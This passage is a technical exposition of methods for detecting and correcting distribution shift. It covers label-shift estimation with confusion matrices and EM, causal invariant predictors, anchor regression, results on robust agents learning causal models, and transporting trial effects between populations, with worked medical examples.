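*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. Months later, the model classifies 5% of patients as positive. The true rate may well be higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to miss uncertain cases. If it detects only half the cases and rarely gives false alarms, the true rate is about 10%.

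Their method, black-box shift estimation, makes this reasoning exact for any number of classes:

1. Train any classifier in the old domain, and write ŷ for the class it predicts.
2. On held-out labelled data from the old domain, measure p(ŷ|y), how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. These numbers form the confusion matrix C.
3. Run the same classifier on unlabelled data from the new domain and record q(ŷ), the share of predictions in each class.
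4. Solve q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · q(y) for the unknown frequencies q(y).

By the law of total probability, the equation in step 4 should contain q(ŷ|y), which nobody can measure without new labels. But the classifier is a fixed function of x, and x has the same distribution within each class in both domains, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y) and the old confusion matrix C still applies. With k classes, this gives k equations in k unknowns, with the solution q(y) = C⁻¹ q(ŷ).

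The method needs three assumptions:

- P(X|Y) is the same in both domains.
- Every class that occurs in the new domain also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, this means that the classifier predicts "sick" at different rates for sick and healthy people.

The classifier does not have to be accurate. Suppose that one has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it detects 90% of sick patients, and a false-positive rate of 0.2. In training, 10% of patients have the disease. The classifier then calls 27% of them positive (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and two thirds of those are healthy. In a new clinic it calls 41% positive. If θ is the new disease rate,

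0.41 = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ), so θ = (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.30

The disease rate is 30%. The weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for the disease and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for its absence. For a patient whom the model gave a 0.50 probability of disease, the corrected probability is

3 × 0.50 / (3 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.50) = 0.79

This last step requires the original 0.50 to be right for the training domain, whereas the 30% estimate used only the predicted classes.

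Epidemiologists had the two-class formula long before machine learning researchers did. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers. There, θ is the true share of correct answers, and the judge's error rates come from a set of human-graded answers.

### How errors grow

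Inverting the confusion matrix magnifies sampling errors. In the example, the estimator divides by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in the share of positive predictions moves the estimated disease rate by 1.4 points. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, the same error would move the estimate by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability in corrected scores from language-model judges.

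For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that with high probability

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where ŵ is the vector of estimated weights, n and m are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, and c is a constant. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies p(ŷ, y). This is the smallest factor by which the matrix can scale the length of a vector, so its inverse can magnify an error by up to 1/σ. If the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero and the method fails.

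In the example, σ is 0.085. Even a perfect classifier could only raise it to 0.10, the share of sick patients in the training data. If half the training patients were sick, the same classifier would have a σ of 0.35. This supports Lipton and colleagues' advice to build training sets with equal numbers from each class when the future frequencies are unknown. The bound is too loose for planning a study because it applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which here means about 130,000 labelled patients.

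Sampling error can make an estimate negative. If 15% of predictions at the new clinic were positive, fewer than the false-positive rate alone should produce, the estimated disease rate would be −7%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. In 2019, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a regularized version, which adds a penalty for moving the weights away from 1. The penalty makes the estimates more stable when data are scarce, but it also pulls them towards "no shift".

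### Detecting a shift

If the three assumptions hold, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predictions have. A developer can therefore test for label shift by comparing predictions in the two domains, which is much easier than comparing the distributions of whole images. Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by removing some of the 5s from the training and validation data. When they removed half of the 5s, the test detected the shift more often than a standard test that compares the images directly. Their test also became more sensitive as they trained the classifier for longer.

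Without the first assumption, two changes can cancel out. If the disease rate rose from 10% to 30% while sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.43, the share of positive predictions would stay at 27% and the test would detect no shift.

### Expectation-maximization

Black-box shift estimation uses only the predicted class, so it treats a patient with a 51% chance of disease like one with a 99% chance. An older method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, uses the probabilities themselves. It is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

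1. Correct every new patient's probabilities with the weight formula, using the current guess for the class frequencies. The first guess is the training frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all new patients to get the next guess.

The two steps repeat until the guess stops changing. Suppose the classifier in the example reports the correct training-domain probabilities of disease, 33% for a positive prediction and 1.4% for a negative one. If 41% of its predictions in the new clinic are positive, the successive estimates of the disease rate are 14.5%, 18.9%, 22.7% and 25.4%, and they settle at 30%.

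The final estimate maximizes the likelihood of the new data. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that this likelihood is concave, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the patients given a 70% chance of disease, 70% should have it. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the classifier outputs 90% for positives and 1% for negatives instead. In the new clinic, EM estimates a disease rate of 44%. Even in the old clinic, where nothing has changed and the true rate is 10%, it estimates 29%.

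Alexandari and colleagues found a partial remedy. Each weight is a class's new frequency divided by its old one, and they take the old frequency from the classifier's average output rather than from the labels. In the old clinic, the overconfident classifier's average output for the disease is 25%. If EM starts from this figure and divides by it, it correctly estimates no shift there. But in the new clinic it gives the disease a weight of 1.6 instead of 3, so calibration is still necessary.

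The usual calibration method, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. This reduces overconfidence but cannot correct a tendency to overpredict a particular class. Alexandari and colleagues therefore added an adjustable bias for each class, and fitted the biases and the divisor to held-out data from the training domain. They tested this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights under the most severe shifts, with the largest samples they used. All three methods use the classifier's probabilities.

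| Dataset and method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EM | 0.00795 | 0.00693 | 0.00022 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 0.00092 | 0.00091 | 0.00104 |
| CIFAR-10, regularized black-box | 0.00090 | 0.00090 | 0.00093 |
| CIFAR-100, EM | 1.72 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100, black-box | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, regularized black-box | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

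EM was by far the worst of the three methods on both datasets without calibration, but calibration with class biases generally made it the best. When the shift on CIFAR-100 was mild, though, the regularized method had a slightly lower error (0.073 against 0.088).

They also corrected a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. When the share of healthy eyes fell from 73% to 50%, EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with calibration that included class biases. They did not retrain any models with weighted examples, partly because earlier work had found that such weighting affects deep networks less than expected.

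### Why the probabilities help

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explain the difference between the two approaches. Both reduce each input x to a summary z, then look for weights that make the reweighted training data match the new data:

Σ_y p(z, y) · w(y) = q(z) for every value of z

In black-box shift estimation, z is the predicted class. In EM, it is the classifier's whole list of probabilities. The approaches also differ in how they find the weights, since one solves equations and the other maximizes a likelihood. To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues ran the likelihood method on coarse probabilities that depended only on the predicted class. It then performed about as well as black-box shift estimation. With the full, calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the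 shift. So the advantage comes from the extra information in the probabilities. (In the example above, the classifier has only two outputs, and both methods arrive at 30%.)

They also prove that EM converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities, is invertible. For an imperfectly calibrated classifier, the error has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the number m of unlabelled examples grows. The other is proportional to the calibration error, and more unlabelled data does not reduce it.

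All of these experiments created the shift by resampling a dataset according to its labels. This guarantees that P(X|Y) stays the same, so the results show how well the methods work when their main assumption is true.

### Uncertainty and changing frequencies

The 30% estimate in the example depends on error rates that are also estimates. Suppose the error rates come from 500 labelled patients, of whom 50 are sick, and the new clinic provides 1,000 unlabelled patients. Treating the error rates as exact gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but including their uncertainty raises it to 3.4.

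*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the confusion matrix and the new class frequencies as unknown, and derives a range of plausible frequencies for each class. The model also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, behave similarly, which helps when a class has few examples. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses a non-Bayesian method to construct confidence regions for the weights that are valid for finite samples.

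Class frequencies can also keep changing after deployment. A developer who estimates them from a long window of recent data gets a precise but outdated answer, and one who uses a short window gets a current but noisy one. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, apply black-box shift estimation to each new batch. They can then estimate a model's current expected loss without new labels, by taking its loss on each class in the old labelled data and weighting it by the new frequency of that class. Their algorithm runs several versions of the model that adapt at different speeds and combines them. Over T rounds, its total excess loss, compared with the best model for each round, is at most of the order of

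V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

where V is the sum of all the changes in class frequencies from one round to the next. If V stays bounded, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the frequencies change by a fixed amount in every round, the bound does not guarantee this.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapted EM to both problems by adding a prior. The prior has roughly the effect of including imaginary patients of each class in the average in EM's second step, and the algorithm adjusts how many it includes as it runs. On CIFAR-100 and the larger image collection ImageNet, the method reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods. The error was measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. A version that processes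 examples one at a time reduced the error by up to 12%.

Other recent methods rely less on exact calibration or use the probabilities differently. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the classes among the most confident predictions. They then work through the less confident ones, correcting each with the frequencies found so far. This requires the top-ranked class to be right after correction, but not the exact probabilities, and it beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, model the distribution of a classifier's probabilities within each class. Across 42 datasets of text, tables and images, their method was competitive with the best existing ones. (Their field calls the task "quantification" and black-box shift estimation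 "adjusted classify and count".)

### When P(X|Y) changes too

Suppose the disease rate in the new clinic is 30%, as before, but the classifier's sensitivity there is only 0.7. The share of positive predictions is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 35%. A developer who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 calculates

θ = (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.21

The estimate drops to 21% although the true rate is still 30%. The calculation does not reveal the error, because any share of positive predictions between 20% and 90% corresponds to a possible disease rate.

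More detailed classifier outputs can reveal some violations of the label shift assumption. Suppose the classifier divides its positive predictions into "definite" and "probable". In the old clinic, it labeled 40% of sick patients definite and 50% probable, compared with 5% and 15% of healthy patients. If the lost sensitivity comes entirely from definite cases, it labels 9.5% of all patients in the new clinic definite and 25.5% probable. Under label shift, the first figure implies a disease rate of 13% and the second a rate of 30%, so label shift alone cannot explain the data. Lipton and colleagues propose a more general check, which weights the old examples by the estimated ŵ(y) and tests whether their features then match those in the new domain.

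Passing such a check does not prove that the assumption holds. Sensitivity would also fall to 0.7 if two sevenths of the sick patients had an early form of the disease, with images just like those of healthy people. The other five sevenths make up 21% of all patients, so the unlabelled images would have the same distribution as those from a clinic with a 21% disease rate, and no test on them could distinguish the two clinics. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if any shift is possible, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine how a classifier's scores are distributed within each class.

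In medicine, error rates often change with disease rates. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed in hospitals for patients with a suspected disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in primary care, where the disease is rarer. By the same logic, a test should have higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in a clinic where the disease is more common. Both changes would make the estimated disease rate too high.

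In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) studied shifts in both P(Y) and P(X|Y). They took 14 datasets in which P(X|Y) already differs between domains, for example because tissue images come from different hospitals, and resampled the new domain to change its class frequencies as well. They then tested 13 popular methods that use unlabelled data to adapt a model to a new domain, training more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of old and new domains. Most of these methods helped when the class frequencies changed little, but under severe changes all except one did worse than training without adaptation.

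Two corrections largely repaired the damage. The first balances the classes during training, using the model's own predictions as labels in the new domain. The second estimates the new class frequencies with label-shift methods and adjusts the final classifier to match. Together they often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the frequencies had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point otherwise. Label-shift corrections can therefore help even when their main assumption is false, although accuracy remained below what knowing the true frequencies would have allowed.

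How much these estimators help depends on what else has changed besides the class frequencies. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) compares estimated class frequencies with the true ones in a method that transfers labels between datasets. On single-cell data, where the measurement process had changed, black-box estimation, its regularized version and EM achieved only 5% to 18% of the improvement that the true frequencies gave. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in different styles, they achieved 29% to 43%. A nearest-neighbour method achieved 69% on the single-cell data, but no estimator was best on both datasets. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) compares methods for two classes and likewise finds that many cope well with label shift but not with other kinds of shift.

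Labeling a modest number of new examples avoids the problem. In the example, confirmed diagnoses for 300 randomly chosen patients would give the disease rate with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, whether or not P(X|Y) had changed. About 90 of those patients would be sick, enough to show that the sensitivity was no longer 0.9.

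## When predicting from causes alone is the best policy

Correcting for label shift requires at least some unlabelled data from the new domain. A developer who has no such data and does not know what will change can still look for a model whose worst-case error is tolerable. If the features can change in any way but the mechanism that produces the label cannot, the best model by this standard predicts the label only from its causal parents.

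### The worst-case theorem

Write f_PA for the regression of the label on its causal parents, E[Y | PA]. Consider every domain in which P(Y | PA) is the same as in training, however much the rest of the distribution differs. For any other predictor f,

sup_P E_P[(Y − f_PA(X))²] ≤ sup_P E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

where sup_P means the worst case over all these domains. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove this for continuous f. The proof is short:

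1. Take any predictor f and any domain Q that meets the condition.
2. Construct a second domain P. The parents and the label have the same joint distribution as in Q, and the remaining features keep their own distribution but are independent of both.
3. P(Y | PA) has not changed, so P also meets the condition.
4. In P the remaining features are pure noise, so f cannot have a lower error there than f_PA. And f_PA has the same error in P as in Q, because it uses only the parents.

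So for every domain there is another in which f does at least as badly as f_PA does in the first. The argument works for any set of features whose relation to the label is the same in all domains. The parents of Y are such a set if the domains arise from interventions on the features of one structural causal model, because these interventions leave the equation for Y unchanged.

### A linear example

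The guarantee concerns only the worst case, and a small example shows what it costs elsewhere. It has three equations:

- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ := b·Y + N₂

The noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is a cause of the label and X₂ is an effect of it. The label's effect on X₂ has strength b, which is 1 in training and may differ later.

The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself. It misses only N_Y, so its mean squared error is 1 in every domain. In training, X₁ and X₂ are equally noisy guides to Y, and the best predictor that uses both is their average, (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error in a domain with strength b is

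Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ((1 − b)/2)·X₁ + (1 − b/2)·N_Y − N₂/2

and the mean square of this is (b² − 3b + 3)/2. The last column of the table gives the lowest error that anyone who knew b could achieve, 1/(1 + b²).

| Strength b | X₁ alone | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

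The two predictors break even where (b² − 3b + 3)/2 = 1, or b² − 3b + 1 = 0. The solutions are b ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 2.62. The effect can therefore lose about 60% of its strength before it pays to ignore it. Mild shifts favour using all the features and strong ones favour using only the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, likewise found in simulations that causal features came out ahead only after a strong shift. (Their tests on real data come later.)

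If someone sets X₂ to a constant c, predicting with the average of the two features gives an error of 1.25 + c²/4, which has no upper limit as c varies. That is why predicting from the causes alone is best when interventions can be arbitrarily large.

A developer may care more about the average future domain than about the worst one. In the example, if future values of b average 1, predicting from X₁ alone is better on average only if their standard deviation exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a similar model in which b varies around zero from domain to domain. In that model, ignoring X₂ is on average at least as good as a regression on the pooled training data. This advantage comes from having few training domains. With very many, the positive and negative values of b would cancel, and the pooled regression would also give X₂ almost no weight.

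### When the premises fail

A developer can apply the theorem to causes only if interventions are unbounded, the data include all of the label's causal parents, no hidden confounder links those parents to the label, and the label's own mechanism stays the same.

A missing parent does little harm if it is independent of the observed parents and has the same distribution everywhere, because it then only adds noise. The dust near hospital A does not meet these conditions, so a model trained there on smoking alone has no guarantee at hospital B.

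With a hidden confounder, regressing on the parents no longer recovers their causal effect. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use this example, where the noise terms again have variance 1:

- A := +1 or −1, with equal probability
- H := noise
- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Regressing Y on X gives 1.67 because a high X is also a sign of a high H, an unmeasured confounder. According to *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), the causal coefficient still gives the smallest worst-case error if at least one of the possible interventions removes the confounding or, in linear models, if the interventions create unlimited variation in every direction.

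But these are interventions on X. If H moves up by one unit in the new domain and nothing else changes, the causal coefficient has a mean squared error of 9, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary regression coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar case in which the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression no matter how large the shift in H is.

A change in the label's mechanism can be just as bad for the causal predictor. Suppose that in the first example something raises every label by c without changing X₁. The error of X₁ alone becomes 1 + c², but that of (X₁ + X₂)/2 becomes only 0.5 + c²/4, because the effect X₂ rises with the label. With c = 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5. For the same reason, a doctor who moves to a district with an unfamiliar source of dust would be unwise to ignore the X-rays and diagnose from smoking habits.

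Training data alone cannot show whether P(Y | PA) will be the same in an unseen domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues say so, and believe that no useful guarantee is possible without assuming some invariance of this type.

### Keeping the stable effects

Discarding every effect of the label is wasteful if only some of them are unstable. If the linear example also had a second effect, X₃ := Y + noise, whose equation never changes, the predictor (X₁ + X₃)/2 would have an error of 0.5 for any value of b, half that of the cause alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every feature can be intervened on, because here X₃ cannot be.

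Pfister, Williams and colleagues work out which features to keep for any causal graph in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019). They start from the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting Y. It consists of Y's parents, its children (direct effects) and the children's other parents. They then exclude every child on which an intervention acts directly, along with everything downstream of that child. Among the remaining features, the smallest set that makes the others irrelevant to predicting Y is the *stable blanket*.

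Assuming no intervention acts on Y itself, the stable blanket provably has the lowest mean squared error of any set of features for which the expected label is the same function of the features in every domain. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket of Y if there are no interventions, and only the parents of Y if interventions act on every feature.

A stable effect of Y has to be used together with Y's parents. If the variance of X₁ changes, the best prediction of Y from X₃ alone changes too, but the best prediction from X₁ and X₃ together does not. Using all the stable features is not always optimal in the worst case. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a graphical condition under which it is, and a counterexample where it isn't.

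Ordinary regression sometimes picks out the stable features without special methods. In one of Pfister and colleagues' examples, the unstable effect is X₂ := Y + I + noise, where I is constant within each domain but differs between domains. A regression on pooled data gives X₂ the weight 1/(2 + Var(I)), which is 0.5 if I is the same in every domain and 0.1 if I has a variance of 8. Training on very different domains therefore gives some protection against distribution shift by itself, and special methods matter most when the training domains differ less than the future ones will.

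### Finding stable features without a graph

Developers rarely know the causal graph. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needs only labelled data from several domains:

1. For every subset of the features, regress the label on that subset using the pooled data.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same distribution in every training domain, and discard the subset if they do not.
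3. Of the subsets that remain, choose the one with the lowest error on held-out data.

In the first linear example, the training data could come from two domains of equal size, the first with b = 1 and the second with b = 0. Regressing on both features leaves errors with a variance of 0.61 in the first domain and 1.10 in the second, so with enough data the test rejects this subset. It also rejects X₂ alone, which leaves variances of 0.75 and 2.25. X₁ alone passes, with a variance of 1 in both domains. Using no features also passes but leaves a larger variance of 2, so the method chooses X₁.

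If the training domains are all alike, every subset of features passes and the method uses all the features. Invariant causal prediction, a related method for discovering causes, keeps only the features that appear in every accepted subset, so here it would keep none.

The researchers tested their method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples that each had one gene deleted. They predicted one gene's activity from that of other genes, then tested the prediction on a held-out sample in which one of those other genes had been deleted. In the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target, ordinary pooled regression did well. In the 269 problems where the deleted gene was correlated with the target but not a cause, pooled regression made large errors more often than the new method. On a school dataset, the new method was no better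 than pooling, perhaps because the domains differed too little.

Searching all subsets is infeasible with 30 features, so for larger problems the researchers first narrow down the features or use a greedy search without guarantees. More fundamentally, the method can exclude only features whose relation to the label varied across the training domains. If b was 1 in every training domain, X₁ and X₂ together pass the test, and the method will choose them over X₁ alone.

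Unlabelled data from the new domain can reveal some of these cases, since a change in b also changes how X₂ relates to X₁. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) adds the domain to the causal graph as a variable and looks for a *separating set*, a set of features that d-separates the domain from the label. Given those features, the domain carries no further information about the label, so the old regression on those features remains correct.

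The method doesn't assume a known causal graph. It tests which variables are independent of which in the available data, then uses an automated theorem prover to check whether these results imply that a given set is separating. If it can't prove this for any set, it makes no prediction. The method allows for hidden confounders, but it assumes that the change of domain does not act directly on the label and that independences involving the label carry over from the old domains to the new one.

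Magliacane and colleagues split the error from using only some of the features in a new domain into two parts. Transfer bias arises when the relation between those features and the label has changed, and incomplete-information bias arises when the discarded features would have helped. A separating set removes all the transfer bias, but this helps little if there was hardly any. In simulations with three variables, their method beat ordinary feature selection when the interventions were large, but seemed to do worse when the old and new domains were similar. On measurements of mice with deleted genes, it made no prediction in 170 of 1,000 problems and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. It could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

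### Anchor regression

Another compromise limits how large a shift the model has to withstand. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses a variable A that nothing else in the system influences and that shifts the training data, such as the batch or the hospital. It splits a linear model's errors into the part that A predicts and the rest, and minimizes

E[(error − E[error | A])²] + γ · E[(E[error | A])²]

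With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals. In the example with the hidden confounder, the coefficient that minimizes the sum is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from 1.67 at γ = 1 towards the causal value of 1 as γ grows.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this sum equals the worst mean squared error over a specific set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which A moved the training data, and their squared size is at most γ times that of the shifts A produced there. In the example, A moved X up or down by one unit, so γ = 5 protects against shifts of up to √5 ≈ 2.2 units. The table compares three coefficients in new domains where a constant shift of X replaces A.

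| Shift of X | Least squares (1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (1.29) | Causal coefficient (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Choosing γ therefore means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. The causal coefficient is right only for someone who expects shifts of more than about 3.5 units or cannot rule them out.

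In anchor regression, A can act directly on the label or the hidden confounder as well as on the features. The data may then no longer determine the causal coefficient, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee requires linear equations and covers only shifts that add something to a variable, not a change in a slope such as b in the first example. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes a version that works with random forests or neural networks. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove what they believe is the first such guarantee for shifts of limited size in nonlinear models.

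### Does robustness require a causal model?

A predictor with a low worst-case error can still fall well short of the best possible error in a particular domain. At b = 2, predicting from X₁ alone gives an error of 1, while someone who knew b could reach 0.2. This difference is called regret. To keep regret low for every b, a predictor would have to use X₂ and adjust the weight on X₂ whenever b changed, which requires knowing how X₂ arises.

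Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this into a general theorem. Their definition of an agent covers anything that chooses a decision to maximize some utility, including a classifier. They consider *local interventions*, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, such as setting it to a constant. They also consider mixtures, which apply each of several local interventions with a chosen probability. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. If its decisions are optimal under all of these mixtures, those decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. If its regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ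 when δ is small.

The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient at hospital B is ill, with no information about the patient, and scores 1 for a correct guess. Someone makes all the patients smoke, and also makes a randomly chosen fraction q of them ill. If smokers have a 17% risk of illness, the share of ill patients is q + 0.17(1 − q). This passes one half at q = 0.398, where the best guess switches from healthy to ill. If nobody smokes, the risk is 2% and the switch comes at q = 0.490. An observer who knows only these two switching points can calculate the two risks, and so the effect of smoking. An agent with a regret of up to 0.02 could switch anywhere between 0.386 and 0.410 when all the patients smoke, and the observer would infer a risk between 15% and 19%.

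Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret. The two results connect adaptation to causal discovery, because a classifier that can handle any known change to the features or the label must in effect encode whether X causes Y or Y causes X. P(X, Y) alone does not generally reveal this.

The theorem has several premises:

- The agent copes with local interventions on every relevant variable, including those it cannot observe.
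- Its decision does not affect the environment. This holds for diagnosis but not for treatment.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes only the variance of the utility and never its average.

Requiring robustness to so many interventions is the most restrictive of these. A diagnostic model that works at ten hospitals handles ten particular distributions, so the theorem does not imply that it contains a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. They also leave out shifts caused by selection.

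"Learned" also has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, which would be true even if the agent were a huge table listing the right decision for every intervention. It does not show that the agent represents causes internally or reasons about them, or that ordinary training can produce such an agent. As Richens and Everitt point out, no method can extract the causal model from training data that do not determine it.

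They expected that the restriction to decisions without side effects could be lifted. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that lifts it, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and two colleagues assumed that an agent can achieve many different multi-step goals, rather than that it is robust to shifts. Such an agent must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions, which is less than a full causal graph of the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to decisions under uncertainty.

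## Transporting results between populations

Guarding against the worst case makes sense for a developer who has no idea how the new population will differ. A developer who knows which mechanisms differ can often do better by calculating the right answer for the new population from the old data and a few new measurements. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when this is possible. They focus mainly on cases where researchers have measured a treatment's effect experimentally in one population and want to know its effect in another that they can only observe.

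### Los Angeles and New York

In their running example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know the average effect of the treatment X on an outcome Y in New York. A third variable, Z, has a different distribution in the two cities. How to adjust for this difference depends on what Z is.

Suppose first that Z is age. In the trial, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among the young and by 30 among the old. Old people make up 30% of Los Angeles and 60% of New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the right formula is

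P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

where the star marks New York and do(x) means setting the treatment by intervention. The average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points in Los Angeles and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points in New York. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting, which they call standardization, for about a century.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age and that Z is language skill, which varies with age but affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. In Los Angeles, 80% of the old and 20% of the young score high on a language test, or 38% of everyone. The treatment's effect is 22.6 points among high scorers, most of whom are old, and 11.9 points among low scorers. In New York, 56% score high. Reweighting by test score gives an average effect of 17.9 points, but there are at least two ways in which this could be wrong:

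- New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos, but more of the young ones score high. The true effect is then still 16 points, and the right formula is simply P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).
- Skill depends on age exactly as in Los Angeles, but 60% of New Yorkers are old. The true effect is then 22 points, and neither formula gives it.

The share of high scorers is 56% in both cases, so the test scores do not show which is true. Pearl and Bareinboim add that any distribution of X, Y and Z that could arise with Z as language skill could also arise with Z as age. If Z were age, 17.9 would be correct. Choosing the formula therefore requires knowing what produced the difference in Z.

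In the third example, Z lies on the causal path from X to Y. Say that a drug lowers cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart disease, and that the drug also reduces the risk in other ways. The Los Angeles trial finds these risks:

| | High cholesterol | Normal cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 16% | 8% |
| Without the drug | 20% | 10% |

In Los Angeles, 20% of people on the drug and 60% of the others have high cholesterol, so the drug reduces the average risk from 16% to 9.6%. In New York it lowers cholesterol less, and 50% of people on the drug still have a high level, compared with 60% of the others. The formula is now

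P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | x)

It gives a risk of 12% with the drug and 16% without, a reduction of 4 points. The age formula would be wrong here because it weights both rows by the same overall cholesterol distribution, as if the drug had no effect on cholesterol. If half of New Yorkers took the drug, that formula would give a reduction of 3.1 points.

New York's ordinary health records are enough to estimate P\*(z | x). This holds even if hidden factors influence both who takes the drug and who develops heart disease, as long as they don't also influence cholesterol.

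### Selection diagrams

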